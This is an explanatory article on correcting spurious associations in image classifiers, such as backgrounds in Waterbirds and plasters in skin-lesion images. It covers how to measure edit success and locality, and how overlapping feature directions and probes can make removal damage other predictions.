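# Correcting a Classifier's Spurious Association: Edit Success and Edit Locality

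## What a spurious association is and what it means to edit one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network to fit thousands of labelled examples, and nobody writes out the rule it uses to pick a label. The network can learn to rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right label. For example, a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may go largely by whether there is water behind the bird, because most waterbirds in its training pictures had water behind them. Researchers call this a spurious association or spurious correlation. Removing one from a trained network is a form of model editing.

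The birds come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to contain this fault. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

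### How training produces the reliance

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The network predicts a label, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average loss over all the pictures. A rule about backgrounds can lower that average, as can a rule about birds. "Water means waterbird" is right for 95% of the training pictures, and a stretch of water is probably easier to detect than the shape of a bill. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, describe training as greedy, meaning that it tends to exploit the simplest features that reduce the loss.

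In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the exceptions did not correct the rule. A standard network classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. Its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% when weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations. The network had apparently fitted the exceptional pictures individually and learned little from them that carried over to new ones.

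Two variants of the experiment support the same conclusion. With a heavy penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every training picture, and the ones it got wrong were mostly the exceptions. Its accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% on the training pictures, while its average training accuracy stayed at 97.6%. A network stopped after a single pass through the data classified 93.8% of new pictures correctly on average but only 6.7% in its worst combination, roughly as expected if the network learns the background rule first.

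The background is the *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are *core features*. A picture is *aligned* when its spurious feature points to the right label (a duck on a lake), *conflicting* when it points to the wrong one (a duck in a bamboo forest), and *clean* when the spurious feature is absent. Waterbirds has no clean pictures because every background is water or forest, so experimenters have to make their own. For instance, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, keep the bird fixed and remove the background or draw a new one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and spurious feature, which is 60.0% in the case above.

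A network that relies on the background has usually learned something about birds as well. Hakemi and colleagues build on an earlier finding by Kirichenko and co-workers that ordinarily trained networks learn the core features but give them too little weight in the decision. If networks didn't learn these features, correction after training would be almost hopeless, because the edit would have to teach the network what a duck looks like. Hakemi and colleagues also argue that spuriousness is a matter of degree. Gulls do spend their time over the sea, so a classifier for ordinary nature photographs may do better if it gives the sea some weight, but this is a fault in a classifier that has to recognise gulls on a rubbish tip.

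### The parts of a network that an edit can reach

A network is a chain of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list, its *activations*, to the next layer. The activations differ from picture to picture. The layer combines its inputs using multipliers called *weights*, which are set in training and then stay the same for every picture. In the simplest kind of layer, v = Wk, where k is the incoming list, W is the table of weights and v is the outgoing list. Image networks mostly keep separate activations for separate regions of the picture, so water in the lower left corner first shows up in the activations for that corner.

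The *final layer* computes one score per label, each a weighted sum of the last list of activations, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose one activation rises when the picture contains water and another when it contains webbed feet. The final layer's weights determine how much each counts towards "waterbird". In real networks, a feature is usually spread over many activations.

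An edit can change the network's weights, or it can leave them alone and change the activations each time the network runs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the second kind by splitting the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part computes activations, the correction changes them, and the second part (the *model head*) turns the result into a label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such run-time corrections are limited because anyone with access to the weights still has the uncorrected network.

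### The test data

Waterbirds also has 1,199 validation pictures, for choosing settings, and 5,794 test pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between water and land, because the rare combinations would otherwise have too few pictures to measure performance on them. Some of the labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels. The dataset is old for the field but still in regular use. Wang and Lu take it as one of their two main benchmarks, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses it to test corrections to a simple classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The worst group there is again waterbirds on land.

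CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task is to classify the hair as blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender, since few of the men are blond. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 1,387 show a blond man. Ordinary training gave Sagawa and colleagues 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Because these pictures were not composed from parts, as the bird pictures were, an experimenter cannot simply produce more of the rare kind.

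The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive is a medical example of the problem. Its 2019 edition holds 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in nine diagnostic categories, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Many of the photographs also show things unrelated to the disease. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the whole set and found surgical ink in 621 images, rulers in 3,445 and darkened edges in 9,187. Some of these unrelated features are associated with particular diagnoses. Bareeva and colleagues found that sticking plasters tend to appear beside ordinary moles, ink beside moles and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), and bright reflections beside benign keratoses.

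*Reveal to Revise* (2023) found that models trained on ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin-lesion images, relied on plasters, rulers and ink. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) traced a reliance on coloured plasters in a network with a respectable test accuracy of 82.15%. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a melanoma detector treated plasters as evidence that a lesion was not melanoma. A melanoma with a plaster next to it conflicts with this association, and an error on such a picture could mean a missed cancer. Unlike Waterbirds, ISIC has many pictures without plasters, so one can check directly whether correcting for plasters affects the diagnosis of those lesions.

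### Why people edit instead of retraining

Retraining works well when the right data is available. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO, which lowers the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, far above what ordinary training reached. But group DRO requires a group label for every training picture, so for Waterbirds someone has to record the background as well as the bird.

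Often nobody has done so, and the missing data may be hard to get. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, discuss a classifier that associates cows with grass. The usual remedy is to collect pictures of cows elsewhere, such as on beaches, but there are not many of those. Bareeva and colleagues mention melanoma detectors whose training data contained plasters only next to benign lesions, so there were no examples of malignant lesions with plasters. Cleaning an existing dataset takes a lot of manual work, and they warn that it can introduce new biases.

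Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, object that adding corrective examples means running the whole training again. They also consider a lookup table that overrides the network on known problem inputs. This takes less computation, but they reject it because it fails as soon as the same object appears from another angle. Timing makes retraining harder still because, as Hakemi and colleagues observe, people usually notice the misbehaviour after deployment, when they may have neither the training data nor the hardware.

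Editing a network may not work as well as retraining it. In the melanoma study, *SemanticLens* compared removing the spurious components from the network with retraining it on altered images. Both improved performance on clean images, but only retraining significantly reduced the influence of the artefacts.

### Where the two goals come from

Sinitsin and colleagues set out the first widely used list of requirements for an edit. It should be *reliable* (the mistake is gone), *local* (other predictions change as little as possible) and *efficient* (it takes little time and memory). They tested image classifiers as well as translation systems, and one of their small experiments shows why reliability alone is not enough. They made 1,000 separate edits to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, each forcing a randomly chosen label onto one picture. With plain gradient descent,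 the standard way to adjust weights, 98.8% of the edits succeeded, and the error rate on the whole test set changed by 3.8 percentage points on average. With Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, every edit succeeded, but the error rate changed by 19.4 points.

Most later work was on language models, where edits typically correct an outdated or mistaken fact. The terms for evaluating edits took time to become standard. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) counted leaving other facts unchanged as part of "reliability". They used "generality" to mean that the method works on any pre-trained model, and "consistency" to mean that the model also gives the new answer when someone rephrases the question.

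*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) set the usage that lasted. Its example is a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. Reliability means the edited model gives the new name when asked the question used for the edit. Generality means it also does so for rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Locality means its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, don't change. The paper combines reliability and generality into a single score called *edit success*, which is the average accuracy on the edited question and its rephrasings, and keeps edit locality as a separate goal.

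Recent papers such as *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) and *UniEdit* (2025) still use the three requirements, though the names vary. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls locality "specificity" and describes the requirements as competing. The similar phrase "editing success rate" can mislead, because Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) use it in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* for a combined score that includes locality. They compare the two goals to precision and recall, where improving one often lowers the other.

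### From one wrong answer to a rule

Editing of image classifiers has mostly been limited to single mistakes too, according to *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025). Correcting a spurious association is different because it requires changing a rule. Relabelling one duck in a bamboo forest does little good if the network still judges other birds by the trees behind them, since the rule applies to every picture with water or land in it. Santurkar and colleagues wanted an edit made from one example to change how the network treats a concept wherever it occurs. They asked, for example, whether a network trained further on cars with wooden wheels would then recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. One of their test cases was a spurious feature in the strict sense, a CLIP classifier that labelled household objects "iPod" when a piece of paper with that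 word was stuck on them.

So the *edit scope*, the set of inputs on which behaviour is meant to change, is far wider than a question and its rephrasings, and no single new answer is right for all of it. Once the classifier stops relying on the background, it should label a sparrow over a lake as a landbird and still label a duck on the same lake as a waterbird.

In another respect, the task is easier than inserting a fact. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, note that the network already produces the right activations when given a clean version of the picture. The edit has to make the corrupted picture produce those same activations, whereas inserting a fact requires creating a new association. They report good results with as few as one cleaned example.

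Editing the bird classifier has two goals. Edit success is the extent to which the edited network stops relying on the background, both in new photographs and in those used to make the edit. Edit locality is the extent to which it behaves as before on inputs the correction should not affect, such as a photograph of a bird against a plain backdrop. Errors that the edit causes outside its scope are called *collateral damage*.

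Aligned pictures do not fit neatly under either heading. The network labeled the duck on the lake correctly before the edit, but Yang and colleagues stress that a correct answer based on a spurious feature is unreliable. After a good edit, the network should still give the same label, but its confidence may reasonably drop because part of that confidence came from the water.

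## Stating the edit and measuring both goals

The instruction "Stop relying on the background" is too vague to test. Someone who edits a classifier should write down beforehand which inputs the edit should affect and which it should leave alone. Bareeva and colleagues show why this matters with a classifier that relies partly on hurdles in the photographs as a shortcut for recognising horses. Hurdles are striped, so suppressing the network's response to hurdles also affects its response to stripes. Because stripes are a real cue for zebras, an edit that corrects how the classifier recognises horses could make it much worse at recognising zebras.

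### Three sets of inputs

A specification can consist of three sets of inputs:

- Inputs that should change. These make up the edit scope. They contain the spurious feature, and the feature is no evidence for the right label, as when a horse or a cow stands beside a hurdle.
- Clean inputs, such as a horse in an empty field. The network's predictions for them should stay as they were.
- Inputs where the same feature is legitimate evidence, such as zebras. The predictions should stay as they were here too, although the feature is present.

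Each set then needs actual examples. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, note that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. For language models, they define the scope with two sampling procedures. One draws in-scope inputs with the answers the edited model should give, and the other draws out-of-scope inputs. The out-of-scope inputs generally need no labels, because the edited model should predict whatever it predicted before the edit. The same holds for photographs, so a locality test can use many unlabelled clean pictures, while a test of edit success needs a correct label for every picture.

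Choosing pictures for the zebra set takes some judgement. Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier to treat snowy roads like ordinary roads, so that it would recognise vehicles in winter. The classifier had learned the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and some of those labels, such as "ski", go with snow. They therefore separately tested the 246 test pictures (out of 50,000) that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct pictures. This is a fairly mild test, since a program had selected the pictures for containing snow, whether or not the snow helped to identify the object. They warn that the edit might be inappropriate if snow were essential for recognising some class. In their larger experiments, they excluded such cases by hand, for example changes to the look of a dog in pictures labelled "poodle".

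For the classifier that labelled objects "iPod" because of a paper note, real iPods belong in this set. For Waterbirds the set is empty, because there are only two labels and the background is spurious for both. What belongs in the set can also depend on where the classifier will be used. The gulls over the sea that Hakemi and colleagues discuss might belong in it for a classifier of nature photographs, but in the edit scope for a classifier that has to work inland.

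Inputs near the boundary of an edit's scope deserve extra attention. In the slides for the 2022 paper, Mitchell and colleagues report that edits tend to fail on borderline questions such as "Who is the UK deputy PM?", which is just outside the scope of an edit about the prime minister. When similar-looking questions replaced random unrelated ones, the measured side effects of ordinary further training roughly doubled, from 0.054 to 0.109. Even a separate model trained to recognise the scope correctly classified only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims in a fact-checking task, compared with 99.3% of the easy ones.

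Skin-lesion photographs also have borderline cases. Bareeva and colleagues found that pictures with pale skin or white patches, but no reflection, strongly activated the network's direction for reflections. If a random sample of clean pictures contains few of these, an edit will look more local than it is.

### Aligned inputs are in scope

Aligned pictures belong in the set that should change, even though the network already labels most of them correctly. For example, the unedited network might label two ducks on a lake as waterbirds, one in plain view and one so far away that it is only a dark shape. It gets the distant duck right only because of the water. Once an edit removes the water's influence, the network has to rely on the shape and may mislabel that duck. The network could not recognise the distant duck before the edit either, so the lost accuracy is not a failure of locality.

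A drop in accuracy on aligned pictures can also be real damage. One way to tell is to show the unedited network the same bird on a plain backdrop. If it gets the bird wrong, its earlier success depended on the water. If it gets the bird right and the edited network gets it wrong, the edit has harmed bird recognition. This check requires pictures with replaceable backgrounds and assumes that the unedited network can handle plain backdrops, which it may never have seen in training.

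### Measures from language-model editing

In their 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues give a formula for edit success. In it, x is an input, y is the answer the edited model should give, and N is the set that contains the edit input and its equivalents:

edit success = average over (x, y) in N of 1[the edited model's top answer for x is y]

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The formula doesn't account for the model's accuracy before the edit, which matters when the equivalents are easy. In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) edited models that answer questions about images. On one dataset, an unedited model got every edit question wrong, by design, but answered 52% of the questions correctly when a similar image replaced the original. A score of 55% on similar images after editing would therefore have been little evidence that the edit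 worked.

A second problem arises when the edit concerns a rule. If N contains every picture in the edit scope, then for Waterbirds it contains the whole dataset, and edit success becomes average accuracy. Because most pictures are aligned, this score can be high while the network still relies on the background. A useful version for spurious features compares accuracy on conflicting pictures alone before and after the edit.

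For locality, Mitchell and colleagues compared the full list of probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(old ‖ new) = sum over labels y of old(y) × log(old(y) / new(y))

The locality score is the average of this KL divergence over unrelated inputs. It is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged, and lower is better. Suppose a bird classifier gave "landbird" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.60 after it. The label stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.23, using natural logarithms. A change from 0.52 to 0.48 would flip the label, yet the divergence would be only about 0.003. The score therefore reflects losses of confidence that don't affect accuracy, but a small average can hide some changed labels. It also doesn't take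 into account whether the old prediction was right, so correcting an old mistake raises the score.

Mitchell and colleagues drew their unrelated inputs at random, which is reasonable for a question-answering model because a random question probably has nothing to do with the edit. But every Waterbirds picture is within the edit's scope, so a locality test for the bird classifier needs specially made clean pictures.

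*Drawdown* is the usual name for damage outside the scope, but researchers have defined it in several ways. In the 2021 paper, it is the performance lost on the rest of the dataset:

drawdown = accuracy before the edit − accuracy after the edit

For models that generate text, the paper measures drawdown by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues instead used the share of out-of-scope predictions that changed or, for a chatbot whose questions had no single right answer, the KL divergence. They note that their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. However, the slides for the same paper describe drawdown as an accuracy drop.

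Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and an edit turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Drawdown is zero by the 2021 definition and 10% by the 2022 definition, with half of that 10% coming from corrections. Qiu and colleagues measure the share of predictions that stayed the same among unrelated inputs the model answered correctly before the edit, which gives a locality of 85 out of 90, or 94.4%. This measure comes closest to what a user would call damage, but it excludes inputs the model got wrong before the edit.

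In at least one experiment, gains may have hidden losses. The 2021 paper reports a drawdown below 0.001 for every editing method tested on two large question-answering models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these models had not finished learning the task, so the edits may have served as extra training.

An edit that changes nothing has perfect locality by any of these definitions, so locality is informative only alongside a measure of edit success. One of the graphs in the 2022 paper combines the two by subtracting drawdown from edit success. This gives a point of drawdown the same weight as a point of edit success, which is hard to justify for a melanoma detector.

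### Measures for classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues measured edit success by the share of errors corrected. They started with pictures that the network labelled correctly, altered one thing in each (for example, giving a car wooden wheels) and counted the mistakes on the altered pictures before and after the edit:

share of errors corrected = (mistakes before − mistakes after) / mistakes before

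They left out pictures that the network misclassified in their original form, because the alteration had not caused those errors. The score is 100% if the edit corrects all the remaining errors and negative if it causes more errors than it corrects. They also scored the class used for the edit separately from other classes, because a method can correct predictions for cars with wooden wheels while making predictions for scooters worse.

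The measure covers only altered pictures, so it doesn't detect damage elsewhere. To limit that damage, Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by at most 0.25%. But an average over a large test set can hide concentrated damage, which is a good reason to measure the zebra set separately. If an edit made the classifier mislabel all 50 pictures of one class in a test set of 50,000, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

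The usual measure for spurious associations is *worst-group accuracy*, which Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. With one group g for each combination of label and spurious feature, it is:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of accuracy(g)

Worst-group accuracy is hard to raise without reducing the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. But it ignores changes in the other groups as long as they stay above the worst one. It also requires someone to label the feature in the test pictures, and it can be noisy because the worst group is often small. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives a worst-group accuracy of 70.65% with an uncertainty of 3.32 points, compared with 0.20 points for the average accuracy.

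Hakemi and colleagues build a form of locality into the goal. They minimise the worst-group loss (the highest average loss in any group) while changing at most a fixed number of weights, which they set to one. This limits the size of the edit but does not directly limit its effects, because a single weight can influence many predictions. In the 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite De Cao and colleagues' observation that keeping a network's weights close to their old values does not always keep its behaviour close to what it was. Counting the changed weights therefore cannot replace testing the classifier on clean pictures.

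The *accuracy gap* is accuracy on inputs without the feature minus accuracy on inputs with it. It is easy to compute, but it can be small even when the classifier relies strongly on the feature, because the inputs with the feature may be mostly aligned. One of the skin-lesion classifiers that Bareeva and colleagues trained in the ordinary way was 83.3% accurate on clean pictures and 80.4% accurate on pictures with plasters, ink or reflections, a gap of only 2.9 points. When they pasted a reflection onto every test picture, accuracy was 50.1%. Pasted reflections may disturb a network in ways that natural ones do not, so reliance on the feature may not explain the whole difference. Waterbirds has no clean pictures, so the corresponding gap is accuracy on aligned pictures minus accuracy on conflicting ones. Neither gap changes if accuracy falls equally on both groups of inputs.

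The last common measure looks at how the network reaches its prediction. An attribution method divides the score for a label among the pixels of the picture. Bareeva and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works backwards, at each layer dividing the amount among the inputs according to how much they contributed. They then compute:

attribution share = attribution inside the artifact's region / attribution over the whole picture

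A drop in the artifact's share of the attribution suggests that the artifact matters less, but it doesn't show whether the new predictions are right. Measuring the share also requires an outline of the artifact in each picture. In one test, Bareeva and colleagues trained a network on two classes of cartoon birds and planted a green box that made the network choose the wrong class. A correction then reduced the box's share of the attribution from 22.7% to 11.8%, which would have looked like a success on its own. But accuracy fell from 27.3% to zero on pictures with the box, and from 98.8% to 59.9% on clean pictures.

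### Three edits to one classifier

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A bird classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures, 800 aligned and 200 conflicting. The table gives its percentage accuracy before editing and after each of three alternative edits. The last two rows adapt the measures above to these four groups.

| | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
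| Landbird on land (400 pictures) | 98 | 95 | 80 | 98 |
| Landbird on water (100) | 72 | 90 | 80 | 76 |
| Waterbird on water (400) | 96 | 92 | 80 | 96 |
| Waterbird on land (100) | 60 | 88 | 80 | 66 |
| Average over all 1,000 pictures | 90.8 | 92.6 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| Average if the groups were equally common | 81.5 | 91.25 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60 | 88 | 80 | 66 |
| Gap, aligned minus conflicting | 31 | 4.5 | 0 | 26 |
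| Share of conflicting errors corrected | – | 67.6 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
| Accuracy lost on aligned pictures | – | 3.5 | 17 | 0 |

Edit B does best on the accuracy gap, which it closes completely, but it does this partly by getting 136 more aligned pictures wrong, and overall accuracy falls by 10.8 points. A network that guessed at random would also have no gap. On worst-group accuracy, edit B ranks second with 80% in every group, well ahead of edit C, which has 66% in its worst group.

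Edit C is best if the only goal is to lose nothing on aligned pictures, but the unedited network meets that goal equally well. It corrects 10 of the 68 errors on conflicting pictures. Its worst group improves by only six pictures out of 100, which is little evidence of a real improvement.

Edit A has the highest worst-group accuracy, corrects the most errors and has the highest average accuracy. It largely removes the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, while edit C barely reduces it. The average hides most of this difference, because edit A's is only 0.8 points higher than edit C's. Edit A corrects 46 errors on conflicting pictures but adds 28 on aligned ones, for a net gain of 18 pictures, and edit C corrects 10 errors and adds none.

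The averages also depend on how common the conflicting pictures are. If their share is p, and both kinds of bird are equally common, the average is:

average = (1 − p) × accuracy on aligned pictures + p × accuracy on conflicting pictures

This gives 97 − 31p for the unedited network, 93.5 − 4.5p for edit A, 80 for edit B and 97 − 26p for edit C. In the table, p is 0.2. If the groups were equally common, p would be 0.5, and edit A's lead over edit C would grow from 0.8 to 7.25 points. Edit B would be only 1.5 points below the unedited network, down from 10.8, so the average would barely show its damage. Edit B's average is higher than the unedited network's once conflicting pictures make up more than about 55% of the total.

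Edit A has a lower average than edit C when p is below about 0.16, and a lower average than the unedited network when p is below about 0.13. In the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of the pictures are conflicting. At that share, the unedited network would average 95.5%, edit A 93.3% and edit C 95.7%. Edit A would therefore lower the average by about two points, even though it raises accuracy on the worst group from 60% to 88%.

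Published averages vary for the same reason. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* lists an average of 98.08% for ordinary training on Waterbirds when the groups are weighted by their training proportions, and 88.09% when they are weighted equally. For CelebA, the figures are 95.33% and 81.18%. Papers often report the average weighted by training proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* does so and acknowledges that this average reveals less about differences between groups. The Waterbirds test set has a different balance of groups, so counting the correct pictures in it gives a third number, and an average is hard to interpret unless the paper states its weights.

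All 1,000 pictures in the example lie within the edit scope, so none of the rows measures locality in the strict sense. Edit A labels 28 fewer aligned pictures correctly than the unedited network, and some of those may have been right only because of the background. The same could be true of some of the 136 that edit B loses. But the network with edit A still labels about nine in ten birds correctly with little help from the background, which suggests that edit B also harmed the recognition of birds. A test on birds against a plain backdrop could confirm this. If the unedited network labelled 90% of those birds correctly and edit B reduced that to 80%, the edit would have caused damage outside its scope. If the unedited network had also managed only 80%, edit B might have removed the reliance on the background and little else.

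## Why removing the feature can damage other behaviour

In the invented example, Edit B probably made the classifier worse at recognising birds while removing its reliance on water. Such damage can arise in three ways. The network may encode water and birds in overlapping directions, so that removing one also removes part of the other. The feature may be valid evidence for another label, as stripes are for zebras. Or the feature may predict the label where people use the classifier, in which case even a perfect removal lowers accuracy. A more precise edit reduces only the damage from overlap.

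### Overlapping directions

A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per activation. When a picture contains water, the point tends to shift in a characteristic direction, called the *concept direction* for water. If the directions for water and birds are at right angles, a shift along one leaves the position along the other unchanged. The cosine of the angle between them measures their overlap and is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide.

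One source of overlap is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 512 activations can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of any further features must overlap with others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then registers faintly as some of the others, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

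Superposition doesn't force any particular pair of features to overlap much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower bound on the largest overlap among d directions in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The bound is 0.61 for five features in two dimensions and 0.04 for 5,120 features in 512 dimensions. In the wider layer, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others still sum to at least 9 on average, so removing one direction slightly disturbs a great many features. But a large overlap between water and birds would need another explanation, which may lie in the training data. Water and waterbirds nearly always appeared together and pointed to the same label, so keeping their directions apart would have done little to reduce the training loss.

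### How overlap turns into lost accuracy

A constructed illustration shows the effect. Take a classifier with two labels. Let u be the direction in which the two classes differ, v the direction of an artifact such as a sticking plaster (both of length 1), and r the cosine between them. The classifier computes the score u·a, which is how far the activations a extend along u, and chooses the positive label if the score is above zero. The edit subtracts a share s of whatever lies along v:

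a′ = a − s v(v·a)

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 everything along v is gone. The new score is:

u·a′ = u·a − s r (v·a)

The edit changes the score for a pure class signal, a = u, from 1 to 1 − s r². For a pure artifact, a = v, it changes the score from r to r(1 − s), which multiplies the artifact's effect by 1 − s.

Suppose that clean pictures of the two classes lie on average at +2u and −2u, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The artifact adds 5v. When r is positive, this pushes the score towards the positive label, so the artifact is aligned on positive pictures and conflicting on negative ones. The edit also changes the standard deviation of the noise in the score to √(1 − r²s(2 − s)). For r = 0.6 and s = 1, the class signal falls from 2 to 1.28 and the noise from 1 to 0.8. The signal is then 1.6 times the noise, so accuracy is 94.5%. The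 table shows the percentage accuracy for two degrees of overlap.

| Overlap r | Edit strength s | Clean | Conflicting | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 97.7 | 15.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 97.3 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 97.7 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 97.1 | 4.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

With an overlap of 0.6, full removal is worthwhile for most purposes, since it lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 3.2 points and raises it on conflicting ones by 78.6. With an overlap of 0.9, it lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 16.9 points. Half-strength removal doesn't solve the problem at that overlap, because it leaves accuracy on conflicting pictures at 4.5%.

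No other linear edit that completely removes the artifact's influence could be more accurate than full removal here on pictures with the artifact. A score unaffected by the artifact must be at right angles to v, and the best such score has a signal of 2√(1 − r²) times the noise, which is what full removal achieves. Subtracting the artifact in a way that preserves the full class signal would amplify the noise and give the same accuracy. An edit that acts only when the artifact is present would do better on clean pictures, leaving their accuracy at 97.7%.

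Bareeva and colleagues use nearly the same formula at full strength, but theirs moves the position along v to the average for clean pictures instead of to zero. They explicitly assume that the network encodes all other features at right angles to the artifact. If that were true, clean pictures would not vary along v, and the edit would leave them unchanged.

### A badly estimated direction

The editor knew v in the illustration but in practice has to estimate it from examples. This estimate can overlap with the class even when the network's direction for the artifact does not.

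Suppose u and v are at right angles, but 95% of the pictures with the artifact belong to the positive class and 95% of those without it belong to the negative class. A simple estimate of v is the average activation of the pictures with the artifact minus the average activation of those without it. Because the two sets also differ in class, this estimate is 5v + 3.6u with the numbers above, and its cosine with u is 0.58. An edit along this direction would harm the class signal about as much as a true overlap of 0.58 would.

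Balancing the classes removes this error but may not be enough if the editor uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect the feature from the activations. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can give weight to the task activations even in the most favourable case, where the network keeps the unwanted concept in separate activations that suffice to detect it perfectly. The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest examples. If the task activations also separate those examples, giving weight to these activations widens the margin.

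Four invented points show how removing a probe's direction can damage a task classifier. In each point, the first number is the task activation and the second is the concept activation. The points (1, 1) and (−1, 3) have the concept, and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) do not. The sign of the second number detects the concept without error, with a margin of 1. The sign of the sum also does so, with a margin of 1.41, so a probe that maximises the margin uses the sum. Removing the probe's direction turns an activation (x, y) into ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2). A task classifier that used only x, and so ignored the concept, now uses (x − y)/2. For a new input at (1, 3), its score changes from 1 to −1, and the label flips. The difference between the averages of the two groups would have given the correct direction here, so the example shows a risk of using probes in particular.

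Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on text classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The method trained a probe and removed its direction many times over. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data. On two Twitter datasets, final accuracy was below 60%.

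Repeated removal shrinks the activations at almost every step, so the eventual collapse is partly due to stopping too late. But stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the feature to remove was sentence length, which agreed with the label 80% of the time. When accuracy first dropped, which is when the editor might have stopped, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. Anyone using a probe can run the check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to apply the removal to a classifier known to ignore the feature and see whether it still ignores it afterwards.

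### Valid evidence for another label

A perfectly estimated direction at right angles to everything else can still cause damage, because a classifier with many labels reads the same activations for all of them. If the edit acts on the input to the final layer, where w_c stands for the weights of label c, it changes that label's score by:

change in score of c = −s (w_c·v)(v·a)

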